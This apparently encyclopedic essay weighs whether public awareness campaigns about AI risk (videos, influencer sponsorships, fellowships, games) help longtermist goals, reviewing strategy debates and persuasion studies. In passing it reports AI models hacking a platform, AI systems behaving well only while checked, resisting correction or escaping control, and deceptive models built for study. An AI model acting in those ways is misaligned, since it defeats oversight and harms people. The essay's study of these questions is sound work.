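# Raising public awareness of AI risk through videos and games: is it a valuable strategy for longtermists?

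## What does raising awareness of AI risk involve, and how is it supposed to help?

Raising awareness of AI risk means trying to get a broad audience to know and care that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Most of this work consists of online videos, sponsored posts by influencers, documentaries and books, along with a few games. Charities and wealthy donors have funded some of it for years, and on a much larger scale since 2025. Many of them took their priorities from longtermism, the view that a key moral priority is to improve the long-run future, which may hold far more people than are alive now.

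### The view behind the effort

The philosopher William MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate, bases the view on three premises: future people count, there could be very many of them, and people alive today can make their lives better. These premises lead to a concern with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones. If the future could hold a trillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation.

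The same arithmetic can make nearly any project look worthwhile, even one that does almost nothing. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) complain that people who fund work on AI risk appeal to the size of the future and rarely compare projects.

People who worry about AI risk argue that companies are racing to build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. They fear that a system with other goals, and more ability than the people overseeing it, might resist correction. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

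In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. By October, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), fear of losing control of AI had entered the national conversation, after OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned.

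Awareness-raising overlaps with movement-building and targeted outreach. Movement-building draws people into lasting involvement with a cause as workers, donors, volunteers or campaigners, as BlueDot Impact's beginners' courses do. Targeted outreach is communication aimed at small, selected groups, such as researchers, students with rare skills, or officials. For about a decade, funding went mainly to targeted outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. A single project can fall into more than one category. For example, a video for millions may end with a link to a course, and a programme that trains a few journalists may end up informing a mass readership.

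### From a view to a decision

A video or game can lower AI risk only indirectly. Someone has to watch or play it (exposure), follow the argument (understanding), come away more worried than before (concern), and do something as a result (action). That action has to lead a company or government to make a different decision, such as delaying a model, passing a law, or giving a safety team more staff.

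People drop out at every step, and the losses compound. The table below uses invented figures to compare a video for a general audience with one for people who already have some interest in the subject.

| Step | General audience | Interested audience |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Watch long enough to meet the argument | 30% → 300,000 | 60% → 30,000 |
| Understand it | 50% → 150,000 | 80% → 24,000 |
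| Feel lasting concern | 10% → 15,000 | 50% → 12,000 |
| Act | 2% → 300 | 10% → 1,200 |

The smaller video has a twentieth of the audience and produces four times as much action. Suppose also that the 300 people in the first column who act each write to their member of the US House of Representatives. There are 435 members, so most would get one letter or none, and quite possibly no decision would change. If a third of the 300 would have written anyway, the video's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference it made, is 200 letters.

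View counts are therefore a poor guide to results. If each of the four percentages in the first column could be half or double the figure shown, a million views could lead anywhere from about 19 to 4,800 people to act. Video makers usually know the figure in the top row well but know very little about the others. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reviews two 80,000 Hours videos that had drawn more than eleven million views between them. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether anyone's behaviour changed, and had not decided what it wanted viewers to do.

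Abramovitch and Chen try to improve a little on counting views. They count viewer-minutes (one minute of video watched by one person) and weight each minute by who is watching, how well the message gets across and how far the evaluator agrees with it. The resulting quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, or QAVMs, are more refined than view counts but still measure exposure.

The table makes the process look more orderly than it is. People who sit through half an hour on AI risk are not a random sample of those who clicked, so the steps are not independent. People also don't always go through the steps in order. Team Human, a campaign by YouTube creators, collects signatures for an international slowdown of AI. On its website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2026), one creator gives protecting the environment as the reason for signing and another gives AI-made misinformation. Both took action without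 mentioning the risk of losing control of AI.

Concern can also fail to lead to action. A writer from the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues, argues in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that describing AI as unstoppable makes people feel defeated before any discussion of regulation begins. If that is right, a frightening video could do well on the fourth row of the table and badly on the fifth.

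### Three ways it might pay off

80,000 Hours set up a video programme in 2025 to cause career changes, motivate people to take action, and raise the status of relevant ideas, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025. Most of what people hope awareness-raising will achieve falls under one of these aims.

Raising awareness can help through **recruitment**, when a viewer changes career to work on AI risk. Even a few recruits can be valuable, because one able researcher or official may matter more than thousands of signatures. Abramovitch asked around fifty people about their favourite AI safety creators, and all of them named Robert Miles, who has made YouTube videos on the subject for about ten years. Three said they worked in the field because of those videos. This is decent evidence that videos can recruit people, but it doesn't show how often they do, since nobody asked the viewers who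 did nothing, and the three might have entered the field anyway.

Moving into AI safety work can mean a large pay cut. Marketplace met one person who had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 for a safety fellowship at a third of that. Recruits also need more than a video. 80,000 Hours holds around 1,400 advising calls a year and lists about 5,000 jobs, so that interested viewers have somewhere to go next. Reaching many people may still not bring in promising recruits at an acceptable cost. The charity spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, then cut back after an internal analysis suggested that they were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as it wanted.

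**Public demand for policy.** One hope is that voters will press governments to act. Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube show Doom Debates, argues in *Donate to Doom Debates* that leaders will not find drastic measures feasible until the average person sees uncontrolled superintelligent AI as a threat to their own life. Shapira thinks people already agree that the danger is serious and lack only a sense of urgency.

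Part of what is missing is salience, the pollsters' term for how important people consider an issue compared with others, as distinct from what they think about it. In the autumn 2026 polling that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Yet AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues by importance, even after a sharp rise.

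This route needs many people to appeal to someone who has the power to decide. Campaigners therefore include a call to action, which asks the audience to do one specific thing, such as emailing a representative. Team Human asks signatories for a postal code so that it can pass each signature to the right legislator.

**Respectability.** An expert or a politician may worry about AI in private but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. If enough well-known people discuss the subject seriously, speaking up becomes less risky, and each new speaker makes it safer for the next. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira also says he aims to build common knowledge that experts, leaders and celebrities treat the matter as urgent, until everyone is expected to have a considered position on it. This route depends on what people such as senators and professors believe about other people's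 opinions, and doesn't require ordinary viewers to do anything. That makes it the hardest of the three to measure. If more politicians speak out, the cause could be the videos or a week of alarming news.

### From one-person channels to funded programmes

Explainer videos, which mainly aim to teach an argument or a set of facts, are the oldest part of this work. Miles has been making them the longest. Later one-person ventures include Drew Spartz's channel Species, the animated channel Siliconversations, and Doom Debates, whose host earns a living from an online relationship-coaching business. Games come mostly from individuals and very small teams.

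Larger organisations have since joined them. Rational Animations makes animated explainers and relies mainly on grants. 80,000 Hours runs AI in Context, a channel it launched in July 2025 with a film about *AI 2027*, a written scenario of how AI might escape human control. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that lobbies legislators, has largely relied on other people's audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, pays creators through a programme it describes in *Digital Media Accelerator*, and requires them to disclose the support. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The institute also held a contest in 2025 that accepted games as well as videos and essays.

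The next step was to train communicators in groups. In September 2025 Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, with twenty places over three months. The Frame Fellowship, which Austin Chen and a co-founder opened the following January, was smaller, taking 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and running for eight weeks, until March 2026. Fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which included job losses as well as extinction. Frame's organisers count more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated seven million views. They also report that 60% of the fellows went on to funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. One lesson they drew was to focus on inputs, such as more videos and quicker experiments, on the theory that outcomes (the lower rows of the table above) would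 follow. A second cohort of 14 began in September 2026, with several fellows working directly for safety organisations.

"Plz Don't Kill Us" was a month-long bootcamp held in Berkeley in July 2026. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes nearly 60 creators living rent-free at a conference centre on condition that they post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with extinction from AI, paid part of the cost. The organisers told the creators that they did not have to mention AI. They hoped that some would build loyal audiences, come to care about the risk unprompted, and be available to call on later.

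Some of this happened; for example, a fashion creator with 1.3 million followers posted about the Hugging Face break-in. But most fellows never had a viral video, and one of the most-watched clips was about a friend who texted an ex-boyfriend. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the group, doubted that the programme could reach anyone who did not already agree with its founders, because it offered no moral argument that people on the left or the right would recognise as their own.

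Team Human, which Spartz co-founded, followed on 3 October 2026. More than 60 creators led the launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). The center, a San Francisco nonprofit, supports the campaign and has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. The creators were not paid to join, though the center separately sponsors some videos on AI safety. Their channels have more than 300 million subscriptions in total, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this is not a count of unique people or signatures.

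## Should a longtermist movement address the general public or a chosen few?

A campaign like Team Human goes against advice that many longtermists followed for years. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, was steering away from the mass media. Vaughan explained in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017) that this was because complicated ideas lose their detail as they pass from person to person.

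Vaughan's example was earning to give, the idea that some people do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Its promoters had worked it out in a philosophy paper and a hundred-page thesis, but newspapers reduced it to headlines telling readers to join Wall Street and save the world. Vaughan feared that people who met this crude version first and disliked it would be harder to win over later.

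Applied to AI risk, the argument has three premises: the case is complicated, mass media simplify it, and a simplified version does more harm than silence. The first two are hard to deny. Whether the third is true depends on what the audience needs to do. A student choosing a career needs the details, but a voter can sensibly back a law requiring safety tests without being able to explain how a test might fail.

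The medium matters too. Vaughan judged each medium by how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback it allows, and whether people are likely to change their minds there. A forty-minute video can carry far more ideas than a tweet, and in far more depth, but it still offers little feedback. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* accepts Vaughan's model but rejects the conclusion that effective altruists should stay off social media.

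### What should people come away understanding?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025, shared Vaughan's worry. But he wanted nearly everyone to help spread ideas about AI, and to be selective about which ones.

Karnofsky advised against telling people only that powerful AI is coming, or that AI is dangerous in some unspecified way. He worried that the idea that AI could soon be very powerful is easier to grasp than the danger of building it in a hurry. Someone who hears both might take in only the first, and then help the country or company they think is the right one to build AI first.

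Karnofsky preferred messages that explain how things could go wrong. An AI system could turn on the people who built it, so building it first would not protect them. It could also behave well only while people are checking, so good test results may be misleading. Companies should therefore have to show that a system is safe before they release it. Karnofsky wanted listeners to be able to hold their own in a detailed argument. That is more likely after months of conversation, or a regular newsletter, than after one viral post, though Karnofsky made an exception for communicators who can explain subtle ideas to a large audience.

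A good explainer video could meet this standard, since the standard concerns depth of understanding, not audience size. But few viewers will reach that depth. If change depends on millions of voters, most of them will have to act on a much rougher understanding.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends mobilising the public through worries about jobs and children, because people avoid thinking about death and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Karnofsky thought such messages, though easy to agree with, were inadequate, because people who know only that AI has caused some bad incidents may relax when the incidents stop, even if the systems have just become better at hiding what they do.

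In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that advocates are talking to the wrong people, and borrows a distinction between persuasion and framing from a research paper on changing public opinion. Persuasion is an attempt to give people new beliefs or change the ones they have. Framing changes how much weight people give to beliefs they already hold, by stressing a different side of an issue. Persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time, while framing works better the more people know.

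Ruthenis concluded that machine-learning researchers, American officials and people who argue about AI online had already heard the case and made up their minds, but the general public hadn't. Most people thought of AI as chatbots and assumed that programmers had written and understood all the code. Ruthenis suggested reaching them through comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts, but considered street protests premature because a first encounter with fringe protesters would spoil the best chance of persuading anyone.

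The verdict on officials is out of date. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2026) reports that about 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Most American voters also now think a threat to humanity's survival from AI is at least somewhat likely, so fewer people are hearing the idea for the first time. If Ruthenis is right about how persuasion works, persuasion has lost some of its advantage with the general public, and campaigners should think more about framing.

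### Does public pressure move governments?

Noah Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues for a global mass movement. The argument, which dates from early 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Competition and market pressure will keep AI companies from slowing down by themselves.
2. At the present pace, safety research won't catch up before someone builds human-level AI.
3. Only governments, acting together, can buy the missing time.
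4. Governments will do so only if a mass movement forces them to.

Wilson also ran a small pilot experiment in which most participants said that a short reading had made them more worried. But the historical evidence for the fourth premise is weak. Wilson says that movements such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion helped make the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change possible, but both groups began in 2018. The nuclear examples are better, because mass campaigns did come before the test ban treaty of 1963 and the missile treaty of 1987. Still, Wilson lists only successes and doesn't ask what governments would have done anyway.

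Governments have also acted on AI without a mass movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. The Trump administration then rescinded the order. Insiders can evidently get policies adopted, but they may need public support to keep them in place.

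Public support in polls doesn't necessarily put pressure on politicians. Kuperman argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that Congress doesn't reliably pass even popular measures unless inaction threatens its members' re-election. Kuperman's example is marijuana, which most Americans have wanted to be legal since 2013 but which remains illegal under federal law.

The best evidence for broad outreach comes from political science. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, found that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business can influence the rules that govern it. Stevens, in *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, describes a similar pattern in Europe, where citizen groups have more influence than business when they appear in the media but lose much of that advantage otherwise.

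Industry certainly has an advantage over civil society in private lobbying. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Charbel-Raphaël quotes. In the United States, AI investors and executives backed a network of political action committees that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

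A worried public can weaken the lobbyists without showing legislators what to do instead. In a later article, Culpepper describes populist politics as high in volume and low in content. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects the same of a popular AI movement, because useful AI policy keeps changing. A campaign to stop at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, would already be out of date. Members of a movement tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can justify new demands by pointing to the number of deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects simpler grievances against technology companies to take over the movement, and fears that paid organising would make genuine public support look manufactured.

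Careful demands can also limit a movement's size. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that protesters who ask company chiefs to pause only if everyone else does will attract limited numbers. To avoid this, a movement could demand a regulator with the power to block dangerous releases and leave specialists to revise the technical rules, as legislators do in many other fields. Leicht's objection is much weaker against such a demand.

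### The people who make the decisions

Charbel-Raphaël also wants more advocacy, but for a much smaller audience. Charbel-Raphaël says that about a hundred people set the direction of AI policy worldwide, and that about a thousand more, such as advisers, think-tank staff and journalists, shape what those hundred believe. Most of them, Charbel-Raphaël estimates, have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Charbel-Raphaël runs CeSIA, a French think tank that holds such conversations, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

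A single conversation may not change someone's views much. In a study by the political scientists Broockman and Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Half an hour with a minister's overworked chief of staff may have no more effect. Charbel-Raphaël concludes that officials need to hear the message repeatedly, from several independent sources. Newspapers and videos can supply some of that repetition.

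ControlAI uses both approaches, with advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails for politicians. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 supported its campaign on superintelligence and extinction risk. This is a lot of support to win through emails and meetings, but politicians give up little by adding their names to a campaign. Charbel-Raphaël counts only about three members of the US Congress who push for safety even when doing so somewhat harms their own interests.

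Private outreach can also water down a message. Charbel-Raphaël describes a joint submission to an international consultation from around ten organisations that privately took catastrophic risk seriously. It named no specific risk because the organisations feared that officials who disagreed would dismiss the whole letter. Vaughan's complaint about newspapers applies to that submission too.

According to *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), private memos and letters to individual policymakers make up 70% of CeSIA's work. In the comments, its author concedes that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders used. If so, public campaigns deserve some of the credit for private meetings, and cutting one to fund the other could hurt both.

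### What is holding safety back?

How a movement should divide its money depends on what it lacks. Asya Bergal thinks AI safety needs more skilled people (*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 2026). She works on a team at Coefficient Giving that funds programmes to bring them in. If a researcher spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join for life, the field gains almost a whole second career.

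In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. No video channel appears in the published list of common answers.

These figures probably overstate the effect of targeted recruitment. The funder ran the survey, found some respondents through recruitment programmes, and mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before the large spending on video began. A list of top influences can also miss how people first heard of the subject. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel, at 14. A student group and a call with 80,000 Hours came years later,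 after popular fiction had made him receptive to targeted outreach.

Karnofsky had also become more interested in direct work by 2025. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 promising projects, such as training deceptive models in order to learn how to detect deception. In earlier years, much of the work was theorising or trying to make other people care. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through marriage to one of its founders, but he says in the same interview that the risk can't become really low unless government policy plays an important part.

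Charbel-Raphaël thinks political will is scarcer than research, because companies and governments are failing to apply measures they already know about. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rated AI companies' risk management, and the best company scored 35%. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on much as it is, and about 19% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. These are one informed person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, political pressure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the whole technical problem.

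Good proposals may also be scarce. A contributor to the discussion in *Our current big stupid* complains that people working on AI governance mostly limit themselves to proposals politicians would consider now, and seldom seriously discuss what to do if concern becomes widespread. If public concern keeps rising by itself, a well-drafted bill could help more than reaching another million viewers.

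Whether a video counts as a success depends on which of these views is right. If the main obstacle is technical, a video is useful mostly when it brings in a researcher. If the obstacle is that nobody enforces known precautions, a video that prompts ten thousand letters to legislators could matter more, even if no viewer changes career.

### How long is there?

Wilson's case also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In early 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected human-level AI within about three years. Wilson argued that plans that take longer should therefore get less weight, and that people who couldn't do meaningful technical work within three to five years might do the most good through outreach. One reader of Bergal's essay, who expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that very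 little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, so they could still be useful once AI does research better than they do.

Mass movements are slow too. Campaigners formed a committee to abolish the British slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Full abolition took about three more decades. A donor who expects to have only two years might therefore do better to brief current officials, while one with twenty years could fund student groups and wait for public opinion to change. Very short timelines favour broad outreach only if people are already worried and a campaign can quickly turn that worry into a specific demand.

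Events may raise some awareness without campaigning. Charbel-Raphaël concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all the campaign groups combined. Yet ministers' staff still asked whether it was hype, and most considered only cyberattacks, not loss of control. Charbel-Raphaël therefore proposes explaining the danger beforehand, so that people recognise a warning when they see one.

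### Where should the next dollar go?

Past success is a poor guide to where a donor should give next, because a programme that was a good investment overall may still be a bad place for the next donation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a video programme spends $1 million and brings in 20 good recruits, at an average of $50,000 each. If the last $200,000 brought in only one of them, another $200,000 will probably bring in about one more, at four times the average cost.

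Charbel-Raphaël's argument is about this extra unit of effort. By one estimate, American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and Charbel-Raphaël would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. The imbalance is a reason to consider advocacy more seriously, but it doesn't show that the next advocate would achieve more than the next researcher, because nobody knows the right ratio.

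The best use of a donation also depends on who is giving. Coefficient Giving reports that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. One reason is that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some good projects, which independent donors may be able to fund.

Money may not be the scarcest resource. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes funds sitting in accounts because too few people can find and check projects. If that is right, the field loses relatively little by paying an established YouTuber to make a video, but could lose a lot if a good researcher leaves to become a YouTuber.

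### Do people have a right to know?

Most of these disputes are about factual questions, such as how often public concern changes laws, how much detail viewers remember, how many recruits a video brings in, and when powerful AI will arrive. More evidence could, in principle, settle these questions, though nobody can answer them well yet.

Another argument for broad outreach is that if companies are building something that might kill people, those people have a right to know and to have a say in whether the work continues. This argument applies whatever the outreach achieves, just as a doctor who hides a dangerous side effect wrongs the patient even if the treatment succeeds.

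This is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that anyone should buy advertisements or sponsor influencers. People may have a right to honest information without anyone having a duty to spend millions promoting it. Honesty also means telling people that many experts doubt the danger. A campaign that talks about jobs because extinction is an unpopular subject would conflict with this principle, and so would a lobbying strategy designed to keep the public out.

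A longtermist also has to think about people who aren't alive yet. Suppose a publicity campaign would inform today's public but raise the risk of extinction by encouraging another government to join the AI race. Someone who counts only outcomes would call it off, but someone who thinks rights limit what we may do for the greater good might go ahead.

Cathy Rogers, a consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that many technical and policy specialists underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. Researchers could test that claim, but not whether people who fail to follow the argument should still have a say in the decision.

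## Do messages about AI risk change what people believe?

Researchers have tested this by showing people an article, a video or a talk about AI risk and then asking them questions. In nearly every study, people were more worried on average afterward. Most of the changes were small, though, and the largest came from studies with no comparison group.

The studies also measure different things. Some measure probability estimates, such as the chance people assign to AI causing human extinction this century. Others measure how much the danger worries people, or whether they support policies such as creating a federal regulator. Very few measure salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with their other concerns. Someone might raise their estimate from 10% to 20% after watching a video and still care far more about paying the rent.

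### Before-and-after surveys

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, ran its first surveys in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group saw one item, such as a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie or an article from Vox. Before and after seeing it, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

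Videos raised the estimates by about 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. This is weak evidence that video is the better medium, because only three of the ten items were videos and the CNN segment did unusually well. One reader pointed out that most of it is an interview with the documentary-maker James Barrat, a very good speaker. The three Dutch-language items were all articles, so part of the gap could come from differences between countries.

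Otto also gives the share of people who became more aware of the risk, meaning that they ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction or named it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item. It doesn't subtract people who moved the other way, so random changes of mind can only raise it.

In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven news items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points. The biggest rise followed an essay in Time in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a shutdown of advanced AI development. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Items from outlets that people trusted, such as The Economist, tended to do better than the two from Fox News. But the items also differed in content (the Fox video was about the White House's response to worries about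 AI), so the survey can't separate the effect of trust in the source from the effect of the argument's strength.

Wilson's pilot used a cruder measure, asking people whether a text had changed their minds without recording their opinions beforehand. A hundred people each read one of four short texts, spending about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The form offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which suggests Wilson expected concern to rise. A fifth of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. A story about people gradually losing control of AI did best, and an explanation of why AI systems might take their goals too literally did worst, but with only 25 people per text, chance could easily explain the difference.

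The most recent survey of this kind was taken at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

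The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and these medians are the midpoints of the range that the middle person chose, so the median can't move by less than a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
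|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with people who knew more. Their result fits Ruthenis's view that persuasion works best the first time. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which is a little worrying because they had heard only one speaker for an hour. The bottom row reflects only two people changing their minds.

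The audience was already sympathetic, with 93% agreeing before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them filled in only the first form. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second form, the survey overstates the change. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two authors.

### What goes wrong without a comparison group

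People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming article can guess which way the researcher expects their answers to move. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. Anonymous forms reduce it but don't remove it, because people may want to help even a stranger.

Self-selection is a separate problem. People who attend a talk about extinction are unusually willing to listen, which could make the talk look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere, but many are already convinced, which could have the opposite effect. Either way, we can learn little from their answers about people who would never have come. Paying strangers to take part helps, but online panels are skewed in other ways. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the Observatory's first survey, warned that 74% of the people on Prolific, the panel it used, had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

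Researchers also usually ask people about their beliefs within minutes of showing them the message, while the argument is fresh and before anyone has had a chance to rebut it.

A comparison group deals with some of this. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the message or something else, and subtract the comparison group's change from the message group's. Suppose, with invented figures, that estimates rise by 7 points among people who watch a video on AI risk and by 4 among people who watch a video about something harmless. The message then accounts for only 3 points. The comparison group needs a video too, because people who see nothing have no reason to guess that they should be worried, and the demand effect stays in the result.

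AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll. In the main round, 500 Americans gave an estimate before and after reading one of eleven short texts. Ten of the texts argued that AI could threaten humanity. The eleventh had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 points on average. The music text was better than two of them at getting people to raise their estimates, and readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Overall, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The people who lowered their estimates offset most of those who raised them, so the 20% figure alone would overstate how persuasive the arguments were.

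In an earlier and much smaller round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Outside a survey, people hear counterarguments all the time. The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more in both directions when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice, and gave lower estimates when they had to choose from buttons.

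AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and its texts were much shorter than a typical explainer video. The poll doesn't rule out an effect from a good half-hour film, but it does show that a survey can record a change of opinion after a message that gives people no reason to change it. This is a problem for all the surveys that had no such message for comparison.

### Larger experiments

Larger randomised experiments do find effects. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity, while a comparison group read none.

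The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, roughly as if a quarter of readers had moved up one step. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance after correcting for the number of tests. This is still a fair amount of change for five headlines, but the comparison group saw nothing, so part of it could be participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They also recorded whether people signed a petition on responsible AI, but the article reports results only for beliefs about what AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter.

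In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger describes an experiment, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford, that looked at more of the steps between belief and action. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceptions of risk the most. It cut the share of people who called the risk extremely low to a third of the comparison group's, and raised the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%.

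The other outcomes followed different patterns:

- All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance.
- Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article.
- The frightening and hopeful articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject in the next six months.

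Roniger says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles might explain the results. Roniger tried to allow for this by asking people what they had felt while reading. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, but so did people who thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article made regulation look more effective.

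Another experiment suggests that beliefs about AI are easier to change than opinions about policy. In May 2024 a team funded by Georgia State University gave about 3,000 Americans a definition of AI. Some of them also read a mock news article of about 400 words on either AI's benefits or its dangers. The negative article, which covered subjects such as health care, education and surveillance, lowered people's ratings of AI's effects on society by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article improved the ratings by 0.40 and didn't reduce support for regulation.

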